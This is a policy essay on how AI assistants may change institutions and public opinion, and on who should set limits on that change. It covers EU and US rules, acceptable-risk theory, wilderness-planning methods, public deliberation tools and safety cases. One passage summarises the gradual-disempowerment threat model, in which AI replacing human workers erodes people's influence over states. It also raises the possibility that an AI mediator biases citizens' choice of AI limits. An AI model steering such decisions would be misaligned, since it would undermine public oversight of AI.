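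Andrew Perlman (2026), in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, calls Hartzog and Silbey's argument provocative and says its central claim is that the harms are features of the technology, not faults that better governance could fix. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires their article but wants "generative" added to its title, because he thinks the criticism applies only to current approaches. The word would not quite fit, since Hartzog and Silbey also cover facial recognition and automated content moderation. Covering so much is a problem for them, because a few examples can't easily support a claim about the design of such different systems.

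According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, polls have shown public trust in civic institutions falling for years. Hartzog and Silbey themselves accept that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time". A further fall in trust after the arrival of AI would not by itself show that AI caused it.

Defenders of automated administration start from the failings of human officials. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that agencies should compare a digital system with the human process it would replace, since people can also be inconsistent, prejudiced and tired. Coglianese and David Lehr had argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies could use machine learning within existing law, including the constitutional right to due process. American courts decide how much process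 a person is owed by weighing her interest in the decision, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government.

This is a sound way to compare systems, as long as the comparison covers the whole process. The benefits office looks better than its predecessor on first decisions, but not once appeals are included. A purely legal test may also miss the value of an appeal to people who lose it but learn why.

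Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson take an intermediate position. As Hartzog and Silbey report, they would allow AI in a bureaucracy if humans remain clearly accountable, if the people working with it can verify that it works correctly, and if it does not weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its care for the public. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organizations under pressure to save money loosen such conditions. They cite a system in the Netherlands that falsely accused 30,000 parents on benefits of fraud and left them without recourse. The case supports their warning, but that system would have failed all of Schmitz and Bryson's conditions, so it doesn't show that a system which met them would do harm. The two sides disagree mostly about whether organizations will keep to the conditions, and records of how long organizations have done so would help to settle the question.

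*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by workers' taxes, for example, has more reason to keep them healthy and educated than one funded by oil. On this view, if AI takes over most work, governments and companies will need people less, and this informal pressure will weaken even if elections and laws remain and no institution breaks its rules. Competition will push each organization to replace people, and as people lose influence in one area, they will find it harder to resist losing it in others. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

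The argument is theoretical and assumes that AI becomes able to replace people in almost every role. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. Officials' freedom to refuse orders has also protected corruption and prejudice as well as the public.

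Even so, Kulveit and colleagues identify a harm that the five checks would miss if assessors applied them to only one office at a time. Each office could replace its caseworkers openly, improve its decisions and keep its appeals, and the country could still lose nearly everyone in a position to refuse an unlawful order. Risk builds up in the same way when each release of a model adds an acceptable amount. To notice the loss, a government would need to keep count, across all its offices, of the decisions that no person has both the power and the knowledge to stop.

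### When expert ratings and counts disagree

Political scientists have the same measurement problem when they judge whole countries. Several indices that rely on experts' judgement show democracy declining around the world over the past decade. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, used indicators that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline.

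Little and Meng considered two explanations. The experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because the news was full of stories about threats to democracy, and so rated the same conditions more harshly. Or leaders might have turned to subtler methods that the counts don't capture. Their simulations showed that a growing bias among experts could produce the apparent decline. They conceded that they couldn't rule out subtler methods but said existing evidence did not justify the claim of a major decline.

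Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt and colleagues, many of them involved in the expert-based Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. They also tested V-Dem's data and found little sign that its experts had grown systematically harsher.

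Both sides have a point that also applies to AI. Counts are worst at detecting conversion and drift, because elections can still take place on schedule, and a benefits office can still hear appeals, after the elections and appeals have stopped constraining anyone. Experts can notice this, but they also read articles with titles like *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which may lower their ratings.

One way to separate the two is to borrow a technique from V-Dem, whose experts rate descriptions of invented countries as well as real ones, which shows how strict each expert is. An assessor could have experts rate a country's courts every year along with a fixed description of an invented court. Suppose the average rating of the real courts falls from 70 to 60 over three years, while the rating of the unchanged description falls from 65 to 59. About 6 of the 10 points then come from the experts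 becoming stricter. The assessor should look for the cause of the other 4 in the courts' records, starting with how often a higher court overturns a decision that an AI system helped to write.

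## Deciding who may set the limits of acceptable change

In the invented country, the assistant's developer alone decided that the spread of opinion must not fall below 20. Even if the number were better founded, people would still ask why a company should choose it. Setting a limit on how far a society may change means deciding between people who want different things from that society, and those who lose will ask who gave anyone the right to decide.

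### Who sets the limits today

European Union law comes closest to covering society-wide change. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, in its wording of May 2026, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable "negative effects" on matters such as public health, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The European Union's explanatory *Recital 110* adds effects on democratic processes. Neither passage explains how to recognise a negative effect on a society, or how much is unacceptable.

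Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The provider normally sorts a risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, justifies which tiers it will accept, and leaves a safety margin. It may release a model only if the risks meet its criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a provider chooses how much risk to accept but must choose in advance, so it can't loosen the limit just before a release. It can still revise its framework later if it records what it changed and why.

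The chapter names four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation concerns beliefs, and the chapter defines it as "strategic distortion" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. An assistant that narrows opinion because its training text favours common views isn't distorting anything strategically. Providers must also consider other possible risks, such as those to democratic processes, but they may drop any that aren't specific to the most advanced capabilities. An older model with a hundred million users could narrow opinion just as much as a new one, so a provider could reasonably conclude that this risk isn't specific to those capabilities and drop it.

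The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, addresses public debate more directly. Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine, giving it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

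It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT its DSA designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there, and that an ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, the conversations most likely to change people's opinions might not be assessed directly.

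The DSA doesn't say how much damage to civic discourse is too much. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* describes a process in which platforms assess themselves, with input from researchers and civil society. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, finds no enforceable threshold at which gradual democratic erosion would trigger action if nobody had broken the law. It also claims that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models ignore influence on users' behaviour. The claim holds for unintended influence but is too broad, because the Code lists manipulation.

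Self-assessment has not produced clear limits. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections between the platforms' first reports and those of November 2025. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin argues that turning the DSA's broad terms into working procedures requires many contestable political decisions. The companies currently make most of these decisions first.

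Developers' own safety frameworks leave them even more freedom. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a template in which the developer determines which risks are unacceptable from its own tests, its analysis of threats, the likely scale of harm and a safety margin. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made different choices about which subjects belong in a framework, and neither needed anyone else's agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked and said it would handle it through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

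American rules mostly concern disclosure and checking. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk but lets them choose those thresholds. It defines a catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident, so a slow change in opinion doesn't count. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but not what a company may do to a society.

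An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own limit. But if the company in the invented country had set its limit at 15, an auditor who found a spread of 18 would have had to pass it.

### What engineers learned about acceptable risk

Engineers and psychologists argued about who should set limits long before chatbots existed. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the limits from people's behaviour. He assumed that a society reaches a reasonable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, and that accident statistics therefore show which risks it accepts. He estimated from these statistics that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

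Starr's method, known as revealed preference, avoids hypothetical questions, but people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or have no alternative. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, rated 30 activities and technologies and generally thought the current risks were too high. If they were right about their own preferences, Starr's statistics measured the risks people endured, which are often higher than the risks they accept.

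In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and four co-authors compared three ways of setting limits: relying on professionals, extrapolating from the past as Starr did, and using formal methods such as cost–benefit analysis. They concluded that all three involve value judgements and none is best in every case. They also argued that people accept options that carry risks, rather than risks in isolation, so a better option can make the same risk unacceptable. On this view, we cannot fully judge whether a fall from 24 to 18 is acceptable until we know what else the country could have had, such as the same assistant with several sets of default answers.

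British safety regulators turned similar ideas into a workable rule, which they call the tolerability of risk. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and a risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives these limits, for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, as a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Since a Court of Appeal case in 1949, this has meant taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

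Suppose a precaution costs £600,000 and would prevent 0.2 deaths on average over a plant's lifetime. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the benefit is worth about £400,000. The precaution would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, but its cost is one and a half times the benefit, which isn't grossly disproportionate, so the operator should probably pay for it.

The two limits with a zone between them could work for some society-wide harms. Imagine that the invented country has 40 million adults and applies the rule to the share of them who can't find and explain an argument against the popular view. It sets the upper limit at 10% and the lower at 1%. Today's figure is 4%, or 1.6 million people, so the developer has to look for reasonable improvements:

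- Showing the best opposing argument beside each answer on a public dispute would cost $2 million a year and reduce the figure to 3%. That is $5 for each of 400,000 people.
- Paying for personal tutors would then cost $800 million a year and reduce it to 2.9%. That is $20,000 for each of 40,000 people.

Most people would require the first measure and not the second. But people haven't agreed on how much it is worth to be able to explain an opposing argument, so the rule wouldn't make clear whether to require a measure that costs $500 a person.

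ALARP also works only for harms that everyone wants less of. A regulator can tell a developer to make deaths, or the share of people below a floor, as low as reasonably practicable. It can't do the same for the spread of opinion, which can be too narrow as well as too wide. Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks applies better here. Four-fifths of adults in the survey chose to use the assistant. The rest live among people whose opinions it has shaped, so they have a stronger complaint about the same amount of change.

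### Six claims to the decision

**Developers** know most about their systems, hold the usage records, and can change an assistant's answers within a day. But they earn more when more people rely on the assistant, so they have a reason to find its effects acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that developers have filled the gap left by governments' failure to agree on a tolerable level of risk from AI. They cite Starr's own view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that it is a sign of autocracy when experts also decide whether to accept it. Their paper is about military and safety-critical systems, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a company that influences what voters think.

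The best argument for letting developers set limits is that governments asked them to. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and governments declared that they would identify such thresholds too. A company's published limit is better than none while governments decide on theirs. Developers are therefore justified in setting a provisional limit until a public body sets another.

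**Technical experts** can claim to have no product to sell. They can show that a drop in the standard deviation came from the two ends of the scale, or that a proposed limit is too small for any survey to measure. But statistical training doesn't teach anyone how much disagreement a country should have. Experts also have a conflict of interest, because Burn-Murdoch's simulated chatbots moved people towards expert opinion, and a panel of experts deciding whether that is acceptable would be judging its own influence. Starr's division of labour addresses both problems, provided that experts set out the options and their effects and someone else chooses.

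In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung call **regulators** "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They think thresholds can align companies with society's concerns and prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. But they admit that estimates of AI risk are unreliable and that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, so for now they want thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Regulators have a public mandate to make these choices, though they have no special knowledge of the right answers.

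Law is slow, however. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the service's duties as a very large search engine begin more than four years later. Governments also have a stake in public opinion that they don't have in the strength of a bridge. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Any government could use a similar power to favour its own supporters. A regulator can reduce this danger by staying independent of ministers and by limiting how far AI may reduce people's ability to find and voice opinions, without specifying which opinions they should hold. It can act sooner by adopting a limit that expires on a set date.

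**Courts** are better protected from governments and must give reasons, but they usually wait for somebody with a specific injury to sue, and a country whose opinions have converged may contain no such person. Courts can also restrict what the other bodies may do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. If they are, a US law requiring answers to keep the spread of opinion above 20 would probably be struck down. Courts are therefore better suited to hearing appeals against limits than to choosing them.

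Legislatures can weigh different kinds of goods against each other, and voters can remove their members. But a majority may accept a limit that lets a minority's views disappear. For example, 95% of adults might be happy with an AI assistant's account of religion, while the other 5% belong to a faith it rarely mentions. Rights that a majority can't vote away offer some protection, and a legislature can also require separate figures for each group.

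A legislature has less authority over effects that cross borders. A company in one country may influence opinion in a hundred others whose citizens never voted for its government. Each country can set limits for the service its residents receive, as the EU does, and small countries can pool their bargaining power. But letting each country set its own limits would also let an authoritarian government demand that an assistant suppress dissent. A national legislature therefore has a legitimate claim to set limits only if it respects people's basic rights and the losing side has a fair chance to change the decision.

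**The affected public** has the most direct claim to set the limits, because its members live with the result. But most people have little time to study the question, and their answers may already reflect the assistant's influence. Organisers can give a random sample of citizens time and information, and report the views of non-users separately. A government that expects to need a limit can also ask people before they adopt the assistant. Young children can't answer, so somebody has to speak for them.

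Each group has a good claim to only part of the job, so it makes sense to divide the work among them. In the invented country, the developer could supply the data, and independent experts could work out which measures are reliable. Citizens could say what they fear losing. The legislature would then set the limits, a regulator would enforce them, and a court would hear complaints.

### Limits of acceptable change

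Wilderness managers in the United States have a procedure for this kind of cooperation. They used to look for an area's "carrying capacity", the greatest number of visitors it could take. That search failed because any number of visitors changes a wilderness, and a few careless campers can do more damage than many careful ones. In *The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning*, George Stankey and colleagues (1985) at the US Forest Service and elsewhere proposed asking instead how much change people will accept, and where.

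The procedure has nine steps. Here they are with an example of how the invented country might follow each one.

1. **Identify concerns.** In a wilderness, managers and the public list what is special about the area and what threatens it. The country would gather users, non-users, teachers, religious minorities, political parties, the developer and the regulator. Suppose they worry most about young people who never meet an unpopular argument.
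2. **Define classes of conditions.** Wilderness managers describe several kinds of zone, from almost untouched to fairly busy. The country would sort survey questions into settled facts, public disputes and matters of conscience, and describe what a healthy state looks like in each. Convergence on the right answer about a vaccine would be welcome, while convergence on care for frail parents might not be.
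3. **Select indicators.** Examples in a wilderness are the area of bare ground at a campsite and the number of other groups that a hiker meets in a day. For public disputes, the country could use the share of adults who can explain a good argument against the popular answer.
4. **Measure present conditions.** Suppose 88% of adults can do this, but only 74% of those under 25.
5. **Set standards.** A standard is the worst condition that people will tolerate, and not a target. The group agrees on at least 80% of all adults and at least 70% in every age group.
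6. **Draw up alternative allocations.** Managers prepare several maps that assign land to different zones. The country would prepare several lists of topics. One might treat the effect of immigration on wages as a settled fact, and another as a public dispute.
7. **Identify actions for each alternative.** Managers might close a campsite or issue permits. The developer might show opposing arguments without being asked, or offer assistants with different defaults.
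8. **Evaluate the alternatives and choose one.** People compare the costs and who bears them, and the responsible authority decides.
9. **Act and monitor.** If next year's survey finds that only 69% of adults under 25 can explain an opposing argument, the country has broken a standard, and the developer must take the stronger action agreed in step 7.

Measuring conditions before setting standards keeps the standards realistic, but it can also bias the group toward the status quo, so the group should look at older surveys too.

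David Cole and Stankey later explained that LAC applies where two goals conflict and people must decide which will finally constrain the other. Hikers want access to the wilderness but also want it to stay wild. Managers let the wilderness deteriorate until it reaches the standard, then restrict access as much as necessary. In the invented country, the equivalent would be to accept some loss of variety for the sake of a useful assistant until conditions reach the standard, and then to make the assistant less convenient. A group has to agree to both steps to set a limit.

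The first major use of LAC was in the Bob Marshall Wilderness in Montana, where managers, researchers and citizens, including outfitters and conservationists, worked on a plan for about five years. A developer that updates its assistant every three months would release 20 versions in that time, so the country would have to agree on provisional standards within months and improve them later.

A society differs from a wilderness in larger ways. The Forest Service can close a trail, but nobody has that kind of control over what people talk about. Rangers can see who trampled a campsite, but a fall in people's ability to explain opposing arguments could come from worse schools rather than the assistant. The participants therefore have to choose indicators that the assistant can plausibly affect and agree on what happens if the cause is unclear. They could decide, for instance, that the developer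 must fund an investigation but needn't withdraw the product.

LAC makes clear who chose the 80% limit and why, so anyone who was left out can dispute it. It doesn't prove that 80% is the right number, but it answers the developer's complaint that the limit is arbitrary better than a more precise statistic would.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The organisers used Polis, an online platform that *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes in detail. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree with, disagree with or pass on other people's, but they can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for the statements that each group supports.

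The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It trained one model on this list and another on principles written by its own staff. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the other on tests covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

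This shows that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less capable, but it offers less evidence about how to set contested limits. The public's two main opinion groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so Anthropic left out statements on both sides of that question. The method therefore produces principles where people already agree and leaves the hardest disputes to the company. Anthropic also chose the platform, removed some statements and decided how much agreement was enough.

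Citizens' assemblies give people more time to learn and argue. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing AI and produced nine messages for policymakers. Random selection makes it hard for interest groups to fill the seats with their supporters, but 60 people are too few to represent small minorities. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have one member on average, and about 30% of randomly selected panels would include nobody from it (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but then somebody must decide which groups qualify. Broad messages also leave someone else to choose the numerical limits. An assembly meant to set limits would need to consider specific options, such as the alternatives in step 7 of LAC.

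### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to speed up deliberation with a language model. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that free and rational discussion could produce a legitimate public opinion. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in small groups, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

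Each person first wrote an opinion privately. The model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. For comparison, a human participant also read the same opinions and wrote a statement for the group.

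Members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time and rated it as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points by the end of the process. The researchers analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. They got similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

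A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were participants who had an incentive to do well but weren't professionals. The result supports using the system where no trained mediator is available, but it doesn't show that the system is better than a good mediator. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe the same false claim, their common statement can contain it.

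The rise in agreement is harder to interpret. People might have moved closer because they learned one another's reasons, or because a fluent statement made a compromise look more attractive than it was. An assessor could test this by repeating the questions a few months later and asking participants to explain their opponents' reasons. Those who had learned the reasons should still be able to explain them.

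### Illusions of consensus

Connor, a linguistic anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that such tools create "illusions of consensus". She writes that people used to reach consensus by talking, while the developers of Polis treat it as a pattern that a computer can find in votes. The developers also experimented with Anthropic's Claude to see whether a language model could help find it. She thinks the resulting statements are generic enough for many people to accept, but hide the conflicts behind people's opinions.

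She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who led a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. He saw "no substantive connections" between the statements that the software identified as consensus. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose 70% of people agree with each of three statements:

- The assistant should always give both sides.
- It should never repeat a claim that experts reject.
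- It should keep its answers short.

Three statements could each have 70% support while only 10% of people accept all three, if the 30% who reject each statement are different people. A report could then truthfully list three points of broad agreement, although 90% of people would oppose the package.

Connor's evidence is limited. She studied media coverage and the developers' public statements but not what participants thought, and she found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. Supporters can also reply that a tool for finding overlap was never meant to replace discussion. Her objection is strongest when an organiser presents the overlap as a decision. To avoid that, the organiser should ask participants to vote on the whole package of limits, then publish the share who reject it and their reasons.

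A further problem arises when a government uses a language model to summarise what citizens think about the influence of language models. If similar models are narrowing the range of opinions in the country, the summary may be narrower than the citizens' views. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models shifted essays in a common direction even when told only to correct the grammar. A model that summarises 10,000 submissions on acceptable change could likewise soften the angriest ones and make a strict limit look less popular than it is.

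The Habermas Machine's designers counted more agreement within groups as a good result, while the critics in the invented country want to know whether more agreement is harmful. Using a tool that always pushes towards agreement means assuming that it isn't. A government could partly avoid this by using the tool to record the strongest objection to each proposed limit as well as the common ground.

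The government could also test whether using an AI mediator changes the limit citizens choose. It would randomly assign half of the citizens' groups to human mediators and half to an AI system, then ask every group to propose a minimum share of adults who can explain an opposing argument. If the groups with human mediators chose 80% on average and those with the AI chose 70%, and the difference was too large to be chance, the AI would be influencing a limit meant to govern AI. The government should then set the AI groups' figures aside until someone explained the gap, particularly if the company that supplied the AI would benefit from the lower minimum.

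## Judging a safety claim when no baseline is agreed

Few countries have held anything like the hearings, assemblies and votes that would settle how much change AI should be allowed to cause. Meanwhile, developers call their assistants safe and critics call them harmful. What either side can truthfully claim depends on whether the missing piece is a measurement, a shared standard, or a decision by someone entitled to make it.

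### Three things that can be missing

Suppose the yearly survey in the invented country had begun only after people adopted the assistant. Analysts would know that the spread of opinion is 18 today but not that it used to be 24, so neither side could say whether it had fallen. Old polls, or a comparison between regions that adopted the assistant early and late, might fill part of the gap, but any claim about the size of the change would remain weak. Assessors could still check claims about the present, such as whether at least 90% of adults can explain an argument against the popular view, because they would only need to test people today.

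Even if the survey is complete, people who judge it by different standards, such as the six discussed earlier, from welfare to diversity, will reach different conclusions from the same figures, and better data wouldn't always settle the disagreement. We can then make only conditional claims, such as "by the standard of rights, nobody has shown harm". Such a claim can be true and useful, but people who repeat it tend to drop the condition, shortening "safe by the standard of rights" to "safe".

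Suppose everyone agrees that welfare is what counts, and a careful study shows that users' lives are going better than they would have without the assistant. The developer then has good evidence for a claim that nobody disputes, but nobody entitled to speak for the country has decided that this is enough to release the assistant. Similarly, a homeowner still needs planning permission after an engineer has proved that the house will stand. An official decision wouldn't settle which standard is right, either. If parliament votes to judge by diversity, the developer has a limit to meet, but people who prefer welfare have no new reason to think they were wrong.

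| What is missing | Effect on a safety claim | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement from before deployment | Nobody can say reliably how much has changed | Old polls, regions that adopted late, and a survey that starts now |
| A standard that people share | The claim holds only for those who accept its standard | Further argument, or a question on which all the standards agree |
| A decision by someone with authority | The claim may be true, but it doesn't license deployment | A public body that chooses a standard and answers for the choice |

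An assessor should say which of these is missing, because supplying one doesn't supply the others. A vote can give permission, which another year of surveys can't, but it won't show what the spread used to be.

### Whether effects on society belong in a safety case

One response to these difficulties is to leave effects on society out of safety cases. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue for this from within the safety profession. All ten work at the University of York, several at its Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

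Safety engineers call a system safe if its risk of harm is acceptable, and for decades they counted only physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. Fearnley and colleagues explain that this worked because almost everyone agrees physical harm is bad, and injuries are easy to observe and count. They would add psychological harm, such as the distress of a user whose chatbot tells him to die, but not systemic harms, which affect whole communities and institutions.

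Their practical objection is that engineers' methods can't handle systemic harms, which are indirect, slow and dependent on politics, culture and economics as well as on the AI system. They cite other researchers' view that such risks are in some sense "non-testable", because nobody can identify them from a model's outputs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly argues that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. A whole country has even less definite boundaries than an AI system.

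They also worry about stretching the discipline, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent workplace discrimination. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

The practical objection holds for tests of a model's outputs, but assessors can also test people. The autocomplete experiments measured a shift in participants' opinions, though only over a short time. Fearnley and colleagues also accept environmental harm as a matter of safety, although pollution, too, can be indirect, slow and dependent on politics. They attribute engineers' success in dealing with environmental harm to cooperation with outside specialists, and recommend the same for psychological harm.

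Opinion is harder to handle than pollution because people disagree about which changes are bad. This disagreement is a problem for bow-tie analysis, the method that Fearnley and colleagues suggest adapting. Engineers put an undesired event in the middle of a diagram, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and add safeguards on both sides. In Fearnley and colleagues' example, the event is toxic output from a chatbot. Insufficient monitoring is a cause, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad answers) is a safeguard against it, and limiting how much people can use the chatbot reduces the damage afterwards.

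An engineer can't put "the spread of opinion falls to 18" in the middle, because people haven't agreed that it is undesired. But she could put "the assistant leaves out a serious minority view when a user asks an open question". She could then trace the omission to the training text, audit the answers, and give users who got a one-sided answer a link to opposing arguments. The method works for a specific failure of the product, so the York argument is a good reason to avoid broad claims about the state of society, but not to say nothing about how the assistant affects it.

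In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), two of the same researchers study how the meaning of "safety" has widened. They draw on the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that words for harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children and now also covers adults who exclude a colleague. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has likewise expanded to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as low mood. They measure this change against the definition used in safety engineering, explain why they chose it, and decline to say whether the change is progress.

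A wider concept of safety can push developers to state which harms they have considered, how they reduced them, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But researchers now disagree about what the field is about, companies can pass off general improvements as safety improvements, and treating everything as a safety issue could make the word meaningless in practice. A developer who writes "safe for society" gets the drawbacks of the wider concept without the benefit, because the phrase doesn't specify which harms it covers.

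### A safety case with ethics at the top

Habli, John McDermid and Philippa Ryan, who worked on *Risk of What?*, also helped to design a safety case that includes wider questions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as balanced, integrated and grounded. The bottom layer contains arguments about the AI models, above it are arguments about the larger system in which people use them, such as a ship or a hospital ward, and at the top is an argument about ethics.

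In the ethics argument, a developer has to show that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. This includes showing that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing all the risk and getting no benefit, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. The developer must also justify the trade-offs in a way that the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, can understand and accept.

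The two proposals look compatible. Fearnley and colleagues distinguish safe AI, which avoids physical and psychological harm, from ethical AI, which avoids social, political and economic harm as well. The systemic harms that they exclude from safety could go in the ethics layer, and the remaining dispute would be about whether "safety case" is the right title for the whole document. (They describe safe systems as a subset of ethical ones, but if safety is necessary for being ethical and not sufficient, it must be the other way round. Only the harms form a subset in the direction they describe.)

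In practice the fit is worse. Habli and colleagues write that safety cuts across every part of the ethics argument, and they want to avoid treating different kinds of harm as rival concerns. Moving a claim to a higher layer also doesn't make it testable. If nobody can measure whether an assistant entrenches inequality, the developer can't support the top claim, however good the evidence in the lower layers is.

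Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. They also accept that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. This is more likely if the safety case must include a claim that nobody can check. The two proposals are therefore compatible only if a developer is allowed to write "not known" or "not agreed" in the ethics layer, and a regulator can refuse to let the system go ahead on that basis.

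### Does a claim need an agreed baseline?

A claim about harm to society needs a stated baseline to be meaningful, but people don't have to agree on that baseline. A passenger on a train is moving at 0 km/h relative to her seat and 200 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are meaningful and true, and nobody has to agree which is her real speed. A developer would therefore be wrong to argue that, without an agreed baseline, nobody can make a meaningful claim about harm to society.

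Conventional engineering doesn't have an agreed baseline for everything either. Fearnley and Habli point out that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that the decision depends on the industry and the application and involves value judgements. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, people would accept very different harms in a school and in a hospital, so nobody can assure safety without considering the intended use. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that uses AI to detect wildfires. Its designers required it to raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month, instead of working out an ideal number.

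Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can rank options without knowing the ideal. We can tell whether Kilimanjaro is taller than another mountain without knowing that Everest is the tallest. He also showed how good reasons can conflict, using an example in which three children claim a flute. One is the only one who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. There may be no agreed answer about who should get it. Yet all three arguments count against leaving the flute in a cupboard, so people who disagree can still rule out the worst option.

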